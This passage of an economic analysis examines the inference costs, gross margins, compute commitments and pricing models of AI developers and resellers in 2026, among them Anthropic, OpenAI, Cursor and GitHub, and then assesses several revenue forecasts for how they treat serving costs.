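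Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated from compute data that Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin was about 44%, well below the 85%. The estimate seems to be lower because it counts all compute, in which case the comparable figure is the 52% of revenue that remained after all compute costs that quarter.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins differ partly because the figures come from different years and partly because the companies have different customers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, so longer or more frequent tasks raise its revenue as well as its costs. A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same monthly fee however many questions they ask, and a free user pays nothing.

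### Paying for capacity in advance

Inference is a variable cost in the long run, but leading developers reserve much of their compute years ahead. They owe the money whether or not anyone uses the chips, so the cost of that compute is fixed for the length of the contract.

Tully counts seven contracts in Anthropic's October prospectus, with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, that total $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of this, or $441 billion. The November amendment listed $895.4 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The share that Anthropic can cancel may be different for this larger total.

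Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of the payments is due in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

At the end of September, Anthropic had customer contracts worth $13.8 billion in future revenue, about a fifth of what it owes its suppliers over the following year. Kahn notes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering them lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

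This example shows how such commitments affect the margin. A developer charges $10 per task. It can reserve enough chips for 100 million tasks a year at $3 per task, or rent chips at short notice for $4.50 per task. If it reserves chips and demand exceeds 100 million tasks, it rents the extra chips at the short-notice price.

| Tasks sold | Revenue | Compute cost with reserved chips | Gross margin with reserved chips | Gross margin renting at short notice |
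|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | $250 million | $300 million | −20% | 55% |
| 50 million | $500 million | $300 million | 40% | 55% |
| 100 million | $1,000 million | $300 million | 70% | 55% |
| 150 million | $1,500 million | $525 million | 65% | 55% |

Reserving is the better choice if the developer sells more than about 67 million tasks. In general, it pays when

share of reserved chips in use > reserved price ÷ short-notice price

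The bottom row resembles what happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when demand exceeded its long-term contracts and it had to buy $5 billion of more expensive compute. It has responded by committing to more capacity. Nolan reports that much of the $895.4 billion relates to Anthropic Direct, a plan to build dedicated infrastructure that will replace short-term compute as it comes online. Tully adds that in some cases Anthropic will itself buy the chips, which, together with the other equipment, account for most of the cost of a data center. Buying the chips lowers the cost of each task if they stay in use, but increases the loss if they don't.

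If demand falls short, reserved chips sit idle and the marginal cost of another task drops to nearly nothing, so the developer gains from selling at almost any price. In the example, a developer that sells only 50 million tasks at $10 each could sell another 50 million at $1 each and be $50 million better off. Rivals with idle chips have the same reason to cut prices, and existing customers will soon ask for the lower price too. Competition drove the price of telephone directories on CD down to marginal cost in the same way. The software analogy's premise about cost would hold in this case, but the AI industry would be losing money.

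Developers have some protection because they can use idle chips for research, as DeepSeek does at night, or rent them out. Renting them out would have been easy in the shortage of 2026. It would be much harder if demand for AI fell generally, because every developer would be trying to rent out chips at once.

By its own figures, Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due over the year to September 2027. Sacra estimates that its revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October 2026, which is only 1.15 times those commitments. To keep the third quarter's ratio of 1.72, revenue would have to reach about $120 billion. The comparison is rough, because some of the payments are for equipment whose cost Anthropic will spread over several years, and because it may buy more compute. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, so $120 billion is well within reach if growth slows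 gradually. If revenue instead fell to $60 billion, it would not cover the year's commitments, even before staff costs.

Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the $81.3 billion share sale. That would pay for its commitments over the next two or three years even if sales were weak, but not over the next decade.

### Software margins or a temporary lead

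One reading of these accounts is that AI developers' margins are converging on those of software companies. The best evidence for this reading is the rise in Anthropic's gross margin from about 12% to 85% in a year. Costs for a given capability are still falling fast, and a company that charges businesses by usage does not have to provide much free usage. If inference becomes a small enough part of the price, its marginal cost will matter little, as Goldfarb and Tucker's argument about small positive costs implies.

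The other reading is that the high margins reflect scarcity and pricing power, which competition could remove. The usual rule for a seller with some control over its price makes this more precise. A seller that maximizes its current profit sets the price so that

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ e

Here e measures how strongly the seller's own customers respond to its price. It is larger than the elasticity of demand for the whole market, because customers can switch to a rival as well as buy less. If cost of revenue is a fair measure of marginal cost, an 85% margin corresponds to an e of about 1.2, so raising the price by 10% would reduce sales by only about 12%. If better rivals doubled e to 2.4, the most profitable margin would fall to 42%, even if the cost of inference stayed the same.

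Growing companies may charge less than this rule suggests to win customers. A company that has run out of chips may charge more, because it has nothing to gain from attracting customers it can't serve. This was probably Anthropic's situation for much of 2026. Scarce chips raise a developer's costs, but they also stop its rivals from expanding quickly enough to undercut it.

Some evidence suggests that pricing power comes from having the newest models. Lorica reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September. This fits Roodman and Bye's suggestion that developers charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it. It also means that Anthropic can't keep its margin by selling an old model for years, as a software company might with an old product.

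Some customers are turning to alternatives. According to Sacra, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling its own legal product. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and so pays less of its revenue to the large developers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a consultant's client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. It also quotes Matt Rogers, the chief executive of another company, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

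So far, this has had little effect on the totals. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the quarter after the Axios article, and the $600 million in price reductions and discounts was under 4% of revenue. Customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. However, Sacra reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so revenue could be noticeably lower if a few of them switched.

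The economist Brad DeLong (2026) is more pessimistic. He argues that inference is very unlikely ever to have a low marginal cost, and sees no path to lasting high profits for either Anthropic or OpenAI. He relies partly on a claim by the writer Paolo Perrone that the biggest AI developer spent $8.67 billion on inference between January and September 2025, almost twice its revenue. If that developer is OpenAI, the claim doesn't fit its audited accounts. It implies revenue of about $4.5 billion for those nine months, so OpenAI would have needed more than $8 billion in the last quarter to reach the audited total for the year. But OpenAI's revenue was only about $1.7 billion a month at the end of the year.

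DeLong's conclusion also does not follow from the cost alone, since Amazon's cloud business has high operating margins. The pessimistic case is stronger on competition, because sellers of similar products with high fixed costs tend to push prices down.

Optimists also rely on pricing power, but expect it to last. In the SemiAnalysis article *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) expected Anthropic to extend its lead by investing its high margins in better models, and thought it could become the first company worth $6 trillion. Their forecast for the third quarter shows how much the result depends on the definition of profit. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, but would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

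The second reading seems better supported for now. If falling costs alone produced software-like margins, OpenAI's should have risen as well, but they fell between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's high margin covers six months when demand for its newest models exceeded supply. OpenAI's 2026 accounts would be a useful test, because its costs have presumably fallen too. Competition would not necessarily push gross margins back to 30%, since rivals also need chips and are unlikely to sell below cost for long.

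Competition is a greater threat to Anthropic's ability to pay for new models than to its gross margin. If Anthropic had charged half as much for the same amount of work in the first half of 2026, its gross margin would still have been about 70%. But its revenue would have been $8.1 billion, $800 million less than it spent on compute.

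## Margins and pricing at companies that resell AI

Many companies sell AI products without building the models inside them. They pay a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI for each token, so the developer's price is their marginal cost. At the 85% gross margin that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, a developer that spends $3 on inference charges the reseller $20. The reseller would then have to charge about $83 to earn the 76% margin of a typical listed software company.

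A developer with idle chips can serve another request for almost nothing. A reseller that pays list price per token doesn't get this saving, and extra customers lower its cost per token only if it can negotiate a discount. Tunguz compares a company that resells inference at cost to a payment network, which passes money along without earning a software company's margins. A markup helps only a little, because a 30% markup gives a gross margin of just 23%, and customers can compare the reseller's price with the developer's and buy directly.

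### What investors' surveys show

AI companies had lower margins than software companies before language models became common. In 2020 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that AI companies' gross margins were often 50% to 60%, compared with 60% to 80% or more for similar software companies. The AI figure came from interviews with several founders. These companies often spent at least 25% of revenue on cloud computing, and many spent up to 10% to 15% on cleaning and labeling data. Some also paid people to handle cases that the model could not. The firm expected these costs to fall, but not to the near-zero level of software.

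The more recent figures are similar, although payments to model developers have replaced many of those costs. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), published in July by an investment firm, draws on surveys of more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. An earlier survey from December 2025 covered about 300 executives, mostly in the US and at companies with less than $100 million in revenue, according to Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026). The table combines figures from both. "Application layer" means products built on models, the group closest to resellers.

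| Average gross margin | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) | 2027 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI products | 41% | 45% | 53% | 59% |
| Application layer | 33% | 38% | 45% | not given |

As these products grow, staff costs fall from 32% to 26% of their total cost, while inference rises from 20% to 23%, according to SaaStr's account of the December survey. This would be expected if staff costs are partly fixed and inference costs are variable.

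*State of AI 2025* (2025), by the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, describes a group of very fast-growing startups that reached about $40 million in annual recurring revenue in their first year. Their gross margins were about 25% and often below zero, while a slower-growing group had margins of about 60%. The firm's *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* (2026) gives margins of 50% to 60% for AI companies and 80% to 90% for software. It draws on the firm's work with dozens of AI teams and does not describe a sample. Its software figure is also higher than the median for listed companies, which makes the gap look larger.

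These figures probably overstate the companies' margins. Both publishers invest in AI startups, ICONIQ's sample includes some companies it has invested in, and the figures for 2026 and 2027 are projections. Companies also define gross margin differently. The Information reports that some startups report higher gross margins by counting part of their inference spending as marketing, as OpenAI appears to do. The surveys are reasonable evidence that AI products have lower margins than ordinary software, but weaker evidence that the gap is closing.

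### Why a flat subscription fails

Software companies commonly charge each user the same monthly fee. Suppose a reseller charges 100 subscribers $20 each. Ninety light users cost it $4 each in tokens, and ten heavy users cost it $200 each.

- Revenue: 100 × $20 = $2,000
- Cost: (90 × $4) + (10 × $200) = $2,360

The reseller loses $360 a month, a gross margin of −18%, even though its margin on nine out of ten customers is 80%. Doubling the number of subscribers doubles the loss if the mix stays the same. Raising the price may not eliminate the loss. At $30 a month, if a third of the light users leave and all the heavy users stay, revenue is $2,100 and cost is $2,240.

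Ordinary software also has heavy users, but hosting costs the median private software company only about 5% of recurring revenue, or $100 in this example. If a heavy user cost 50 times as much as a light one, light users would cost 17 cents each and heavy users about $8.50, so every customer would be profitable. Uneven use makes a flat price unworkable only when the heaviest users cost more than the price.

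The next table shows how several changes would affect the same 100 subscribers, assuming that nobody leaves and that only the cap changes anyone's usage.

| Plan | Revenue | Cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 flat, no limit | $2,000 | $2,360 | −18% |
| $20 flat, each user capped at $40 of tokens | $2,000 | $760 | 62% |
| $20 including $20 of tokens, more sold at cost | $3,800 | $2,360 | 38% |
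| All tokens billed at cost plus 30% | $3,068 | $2,360 | 23% |
| $20 flat, half the work sent to a model costing a tenth as much | $2,000 | $1,298 | 35% |

The cap gives the best margin but takes away most of what heavy users were getting. Billing for all tokens would cut a light user's bill to $5.20 and raise a heavy user's to $260.

### Limits, credits and cheaper models in coding tools

Coding tools ran into this problem early because their users moved quickly from short questions to agents. On June 16, 2025, Cursor replaced the limit of 500 requests a month on its $20 plan with a limit on compute. It explained that newer models could use more tokens on each request, and that the hardest requests cost an order of magnitude more than simple ones (quoted in Willison (2025), in *Cursor*). The new plan included $20 of leading models' output at the developers' list prices, and users could buy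 more at cost. Cursor (2025) later apologized for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected charges.

Dotan (2025), in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*, reported that Cursor's gross margin was still negative that August, mainly because some individual subscribers' usage left the company with large bills from Anthropic. Business customers were more profitable because they paid for usage on top of a per-user fee.

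Model developers also struggled with heavy users of their own subscriptions. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage". Tessl (2025) reports that by August Replit, another coding company, had introduced "effort-based pricing", which charges more for complex tasks.

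Microsoft's GitHub made a larger change in 2026 to the pricing of its coding tool, Copilot. It had charged users by the request, so a short question could cost the same as an agent session lasting hours. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising inference cost and that this was "no longer sustainable". From June 1, each plan came with credits equal to its price, so a $10 monthly plan included $10 of credits. Users spend these credits at each model's list price per token.

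If GitHub paid list price for models, it would make no gross profit on a customer who used every credit. Its margin therefore depends on unused credits and on paying less than list price. GitHub lets businesses pool their employees' credits, so fewer go unused.

Cursor reduced its costs by sending more work to cheaper models, including its own. Its chief executive told staff on January 5, 2026 that the company had to build its own model, according to 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of Cursor's history. Cursor released Composer 2, which is based on Kimi K2.5, that March. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* gives its price as $2.50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $15 for GPT-5.4. A later version, Composer 2.5, came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to *Cursor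 Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

The Information puts Cursor's gross margin at −23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. By April it was slightly positive, which Sacra attributes to Composer and cheaper routing. The shift toward large companies, which had come to provide about 60% of revenue, may also have contributed.

When a reseller trains its own model, it replaces some of its marginal cost with a fixed cost, which makes its business more like ordinary software. Suppose training costs $100 million and lets a reseller move half of its work to a model that costs a tenth as much to run. A company that spends $50 million a month on tokens would save $22.5 million a month and recover the training cost in under five months. At $1 million a month, recovering it would take more than 18 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Small resellers can still route work to open-weight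 models that others have trained.

### Competing with the supplier

A developer can offer a flat subscription that its resellers cannot match. If the $2,360 in the earlier example is the list price of the tokens, and the developer earns a gross margin of 85% on them, serving the same 100 people costs the developer $354. The developer would then make a gross margin of 82% on the $20 plan that loses money for the reseller. The 85% is an average across Anthropic's business, so the real gap could be smaller. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) similarly reports that Cursor had little freedom to set prices while Anthropic and OpenAI sold cheap flat-rate plans.

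A company that relies on a competitor's models also risks losing access to them. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's chips would let it offer more capable models at lower cost. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the end date. OpenAI said it was doing so because it doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. A company that sells software on discs does not face this risk, because a supplier cannot withdraw copies it has already sold.

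### Charging for completed work

Some resellers charge for results, so customers do not see the token bill. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 each time its AI agent Fin resolves a customer's problem, however many messages that takes. Leena AI sells software that handles employees' requests to departments such as HR and IT. According to Bessemer Venture Partners, the company first charged for usage, but customers became wary of using the product, and revenue grew faster after the company switched to charging for results.

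Charging this way moves the risk of failure from the customer to the seller. If the seller earns a price P for each success, pays c for each attempt and succeeds with probability p, then

gross margin = 1 − c ÷ (p × P)

If each attempt by an AI agent costs 30 cents and each success earns 99 cents, the margin is 62% when the agent succeeds 80% of the time, 39% when it succeeds half the time, and zero when it succeeds about 30% of the time. A better model can therefore raise the margin even if its tokens cost the same.

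Costs per attempt can also change without warning. One company in ICONIQ's report budgeted ten cents for each run of an agent, but the cost rose above $1.50 as the agent retried and corrected its work. At a price of 99 cents per result, that increase would turn a 90% margin into a loss, even if every run succeeded.

Charging for results also requires the buyer and seller to agree on what counts as success, which is easier for a support ticket than for a strategy memo. Only a minority of companies charge this way, though their share rose from 18% to 23% between ICONIQ's two most recent surveys, while the share charging for usage rose from 35% to 42%. Subscriptions were still the most common model, and many companies combine several models. In June 2026, Microsoft did so with Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, charging for usage on top of a subscription that starts at $30 a month, according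 to 张's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*, a Chinese report on corporate AI budgets.

### Customers' budgets

Usage-based pricing shifts the cost of heavy use to the customer. Uber had encouraged its employees to use AI and ranked teams by how much they used. It spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Angelo (2026). Andrew Macdonald, its chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect this usage to more useful features for customers. Uber then capped spending on each tool at $1,500 per employee per month, 张 reports.

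Complaints about the cost of AI were common by mid-2026. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites Ramp AI Index figures showing that the businesses using AI most heavily spent around $7,500 per employee on it each month. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". It also reported a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

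Cheaper tokens did not prevent these overruns. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that another Bain study found token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. Those figures imply that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

Metered pricing gives a company a reason to discourage its employees from using software, which it doesn't have once it has paid for an ordinary license. Suppose an employee could give an agent 100 tasks a month, with values spread evenly between zero and $10. Under a flat fee, the employee would hand over all 100. At $2 per task, only 80 are worth doing, and dropping the other 20 saves $40 while losing work worth $20. But if each task costs the developer only 30 cents to run, 17 of those 20 were worth more than they cost to run. A developer's high margins can therefore reduce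 use more than the cost of inference alone would.

Companies rarely know what each task is worth, so they use cruder rules. Citi switched off Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on June 24, 2026, after its AI supplier moved from flat prices to usage-based billing. Citi told staff to use cheaper models for simple work, according to *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026), which summarizes reporting by 404 Media. An internal email used GitHub's term "AI Credits", so the supplier was probably GitHub.

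In October, a leaked memo from the consulting firm Accenture said the company would centrally fund $29 of Claude use per person per month and charge anything more to project budgets. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) notes that Accenture denied setting a hard limit and said the figure illustrated one part of its funding approach. Even by Accenture's account, an employee who wants to use more has to find a project to pay for it.

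Some companies preferred to make each use cheaper. Rogelberg reports that by August Uber was reusing more cached text, had changed its default model settings and was showing engineers what their usage cost. Its cost per token fell while the number of employees using leading AI tools quadrupled, though Uber did not say whether it was using more computing in total. Others saw limits as a mistake. Cohen (2026) argued in *Our AI agent experience* that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from falling behind. 张 reports that the data company Databricks set no limit on its engineers' AI budgets.

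### Software companies whose margins barely moved

Established software companies have mostly added AI without a visible fall in gross margin. CloudZero (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Benchmarkit in which the median software gross margin stayed above 80% for four years. The finance chief of Wix, which sells website-building tools, told investors in May 2026 that the margin on its main subscriptions was stable because AI costs "remained minimal". Doximity, a network for doctors, told the US securities regulator that its AI spending was "not material" in the nine months to December 2025. CloudZero sells software for tracking such costs and would benefit if they were a bigger problem, so its account of this evidence is more credible.

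The main reason is probably that AI is a small part of what these companies sell. If a light user's tokens cost $4 a month, that is 20% of a $20 AI subscription but only 4% of a $100 software subscription. If a quarter of the software company's customers use the AI features that much and the rest don't use them, tokens cost the company 1% of revenue. Many AI features also do short, predictable jobs, such as summarizing a page, which small models can handle.

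GitHub charges differently for the two kinds of use within a single product. Suggestions that complete a line of code remain part of every plan and use no credits, while chats and agent sessions use credits. Completions are apparently cheap enough to sell like software, whereas an agent session can use up a month's credits.

Software companies' margins may therefore fall as their customers start using agents. CloudZero illustrates this with a company that has $100 million in revenue and an 80% gross margin. Its margin drops to 72% after it adds AI features that cost $8 million a year, and to 64% once AI becomes central to the product and costs $16 million. According to Activant Capital, Adobe's management has conceded that AI has structurally lower margins because inference costs grow with use. Activant also cites a projection by the investment bank William Blair that software margins will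 settle at 60% to 70%.

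## Revenue and adoption forecasts that assume software costs

Some forecasts of AI revenue, most clearly estimates of AI's total market, leave out the cost of inference. The leading developers plan to spend large sums on inference, but they expect their gross margins to rise to about the level of software companies'.

### Four questions to ask of a forecast

Forecasters rarely state what they assume about inference, but four questions usually bring it out.

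1. Does serving cost grow with use? If a forecast leaves this out, it treats each extra task as free to supply.
2. Is there a limit on compute supply? Without one, sales can grow as fast as demand, even if nobody has built the data centers yet.
3. Does adoption depend on the price per task? It does when customers pay by the task, but much less when they pay a flat fee.
4. Does quality depend on spending? If it does, a forecaster can't combine the best results a model has achieved with the cost of an ordinary answer.

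The questions cover the software analogy's premises about cost, capacity and the full product, as well as the effect of price on demand. Leaving one out is not always a mistake. Short chat answers, for example, cost so little that including serving costs may barely change a forecast of chatbot subscriptions. The test is more useful for finding which numbers to change and seeing how much the forecast changes as a result.

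### Market estimates based on what AI could do

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell investors its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) defines a "total addressable market" as the annual revenue a company would collect if it had every possible customer. Anthropic counted all the work that AI models could complete, so its figure reflects the cost of human labor rather than spending on software. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year.

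The prospectus points to more than $40 trillion in annual value from knowledge workers, according to Lorica, who adds that this is not the same as revenue available to AI companies. Getting from one to the other takes at least two more steps:

revenue = value of the work × share worth giving to AI × price as a fraction of the work's value

If half of $30 trillion in work were worth giving to AI, at a fifth of its current cost, AI revenue would be $3 trillion. Both fractions are invented, but any realistic ones would also put revenue far below $30 trillion.

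Cheap inference raises the fraction of work worth giving to AI, but it also lets rivals undercut each other, which lowers the fraction of a worker's pay that AI companies can charge. To collect the full $30 trillion, they would need inference cheap enough for every task and customers who still paid as much as they pay people. This is the conflict between Rifkin's forecast of falling prices and the software industry's hope of keeping them up.

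Lorica also doubts that today's customers are typical. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may write more of it, so there can be new work for coding agents for a long time. But a company that processes insurance claims faster doesn't get more claims to process.

### The developers' own projections

Anthropic's 2025 plan initially looks like a forecast based on software costs. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports that the company expected revenue of $4.7 billion in 2025, $15.2 billion in 2026, $38.9 billion in 2027 and as much as $70 billion in 2028. Anthropic expected its gross margin to rise from −94% in 2024 to 50% in 2025 and up to 77% in 2028, close to the median for listed software companies. In December 2025, it cut its margin estimate for that year to 40%, according to The Information.

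But the plan included serving costs that grew with use. Serving customers would cost about $2.4 billion in 2025 at a 50% margin, and $16 billion in 2028 at a 77% margin. Revenue would grow 15-fold and serving costs sevenfold, so serving costs per dollar of revenue would fall by a little more than half in three years. The cost of providing a fixed level of capability falls perhaps 5- to 13-fold in one year. Anthropic could therefore pass nearly all of the technical savings on to customers, through lower prices or longer reasoning, and still reach a 77% margin. The plan depended much more on finding $70 billion of demand than on inference becoming nearly free.

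OpenAI's forecasts show even more clearly that extra revenue brings extra costs. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that the company expected about $200 billion in revenue in 2030. By February 2026 the forecast had risen to more than $280 billion, according to Ghaffary's (2026) *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. OpenAI also raised its forecast of the cash it would use through 2030 by about $111 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. A software company that expected 40% more revenue would normally expect to need less cash from investors.

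Most of the $665 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on training and running models through 2030 was for training, which The Decoder puts at nearly $440 billion. That leaves about $225 billion for inference. If inference cost 50% more than planned, planned spending would rise by about $110 billion, roughly the size of the February revision.

OpenAI also lowered its expected margin, from a target of 70% by 2029 to between 52% and 67%, according to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm. Applying these margins to the 2030 revenue forecasts gives a rough estimate of the effect.

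| | Earlier forecast | February 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2030 | $200 billion | $284 billion |
| Gross margin | 70% | 52% to 67% |
| Serving cost | $60 billion | $94 billion to $136 billion |
| Gross profit | $140 billion | $148 billion to $190 billion |

Expected gross profit went up, but serving cost grew faster than revenue even at the top of the new range.

OpenAI expected its 2030 revenue to come about equally from consumers and businesses, according to Newswav's *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030*. The price per task matters much less to the consumers, because most of them pay a flat fee or nothing. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, so a forecast for Anthropic that ignores the price per task omits a factor that most of its customers respond to.

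The Information reports that OpenAI projected $2.4 billion in ad revenue for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $102 billion for 2030, more than a third of its total revenue for that year. The company had only started testing ads in February 2026. The investor Jim Chanos suggested that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses".

The ad forecast's size is probably a bigger problem than serving cost. Its $102 billion is about seven times the top of the range that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for ads without growth in users. Free users cost OpenAI only about $5 each in 2025. If ChatGPT had 2 billion users in 2030, twice as many as in August 2026, the forecast would require about $51 in ad revenue per user, so the cost of chat could rise several times and still be below that.

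Free users would cost much more to serve if they got agents. The 50-step agent run in the earlier example cost $1.93 with caching, at typical list prices. One such run a week would cost about $100 a year, roughly twice the $51 in ad revenue per user. Even if a developer's own cost were only 15% of the list price, the runs would take up $15 of that revenue. The forecast is therefore much less compatible with giving everyone the full product for free than with giving everyone cheap answers.

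### From a margin to a number of chips

The gross margin assumed in a revenue forecast also determines how much compute the forecast implies. If a developer expects $100 billion in annual revenue, lowering the assumed margin from 80% to 50% raises its serving cost from $20 billion to $50 billion a year.

According to PitchBook, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips that use more than 300 megawatts of power. At that rate, $30 billion a year pays for twice that, or about 440,000 chips and 600 megawatts.

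A developer that builds its own data centers gets far more computing capacity for the money. Newswav reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of 30 gigawatts at $1.4 trillion, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $9.3 billion per gigawatt per year, before electricity, staff and interest.

| Source of compute | Cost per gigawatt-year | Capacity for $20 billion a year | Capacity for $50 billion a year | Difference |
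|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting, at SpaceX's price | $50 billion | 0.4 GW | 1.0 GW | 0.6 GW |
| Building, at OpenAI's planned cost | $9.3 billion | 2.1 GW | 5.4 GW | 3.2 GW |

If the chips use as much power as those in the SpaceX contract, the larger difference is about 2.4 million chips. The fivefold gap between the rows has several likely causes. SpaceX's price, which works out at $7.78 per chip-hour, includes its profit and operating costs, Anthropic signed the contract during a shortage, and the published capacity is a minimum. But the building cost leaves out several expenses and assumes that the equipment lasts five years.

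In both cases, the forecast with a 50% margin requires 2.5 times as much compute as the one with an 80% margin. This holds only if the margin is lower because each dollar of revenue takes more chips. If the chips cost more, as some of Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026, the developer pays more for the same capacity.

The same conversion can be applied to the market estimates. A tenth of the $30 trillion market would be $3 trillion in revenue, which even at an 85% gross margin would involve $450 billion a year in serving costs. At OpenAI's planned building cost, that corresponds to about 48 gigawatts for inference alone, 1.6 times the capacity Altman described. Better chips and algorithms will reduce the requirement, but meeting it would still take a very large amount of construction.

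### Forecasts that include the cost

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) contains one of the best-known estimates that account for cost. It compared the cost of building a computer vision system accurate enough for each task, such as checking products for defects, with the wages the system would save. At the prices of the time, automation was worthwhile for tasks that made up only 23% of the wages paid for work computer vision could do.

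Their result is now mostly of historical interest. It concerned systems built for a single task, and much of their cost was the fixed cost of building them, which a small firm could not spread over enough work. A general model shared by many firms largely removes that problem, but it still costs money to run. The method is still sound, and it shows how far an estimate can fall when the forecaster counts only the tasks worth automating instead of every task that could be automated.

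PitchBook's valuation of Anthropic from June 2026 worked backward from the company's price. Investors had valued it at $965 billion. The standard formula for the value of a steadily growing company is

value = free cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (the money left after all costs, taxes and investment) in 2030, assuming a required return of 12% and long-term growth of 3%. Recalculating with those rates and discounting back three to four years at 12% gives almost the same range. PitchBook then assumed that gross margins of 40% to 50% would leave 30% to 35% of revenue as free cash flow. On that basis, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue.

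PitchBook also valued the company in three other cases:

| Case | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | under 35% | $150 billion to $200 billion | $180 billion to $290 billion |
| Base | 40% to 50% | $250 billion to $350 billion | $550 billion to $875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400 billion to $500 billion | $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion |

These margins are net of all compute costs, including training, so they are not comparable with the 85% in Anthropic's accounts. The valuation does not account for limits on compute supply or the effect of prices on demand, so its revenue figures are still mostly assumptions.

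The PitchBook analyst behind it went further a month later. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, calculated what a business pays for a completed task, including the time its staff lose when an attempt fails:

cost per completed task = (cost per attempt + cost of a failure × (1 − p)) ÷ p

Here p is the success rate. Rolfes assumed that a failure wastes $17 of an employee's time. Claude Opus 4.8, at 60 cents per attempt and an assumed success rate of 90%, then costs $2.56 per completed task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, at 13 cents and an assumed 75%, costs $5.83. The comparison suggests that token prices can matter little for adoption where mistakes are expensive. Halving the price of Opus would lower its cost per completed task by 13%, while raising its success rate from 90% to 95% would lower it by 40%. Because the success rates are assumptions, the comparison doesn't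 show that Opus is the better buy.

Rolfes' estimate of developers' margins is weaker because it assumes that every model costs the same to serve. It takes a cost of $6 to $8 per million output tokens for a leading model and applies the $7 midpoint to all models, which gives Opus 4.8 a margin of 72% and GPT-5.6 Luna a margin of −17%. Luna is OpenAI's budget model, priced at $6, so it very likely costs much less to run than Opus. The claim that the cheapest models sell below cost therefore has little support.

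The table below applies the four questions to these forecasts. The developers' plans are confidential, and "not reported" means press accounts of those plans do not cover the point.

| Forecast | Does serving cost grow with use? | Is compute limited? | Does adoption depend on price per task? | Does quality depend on spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market of $30 trillion or more | No | No | No | No |
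| Anthropic's 2025 plan | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI's February 2026 plan | Yes | Partly, through a compute budget | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI's ad forecast | Not reported | Not reported | No, since use is free | Not reported |
| Svanberg and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| PitchBook's valuation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rolfes' cost per task | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, through success rates |

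None of them includes a physical limit on the number of chips, although a chip shortage was one of the main influences on Anthropic's results in 2026.

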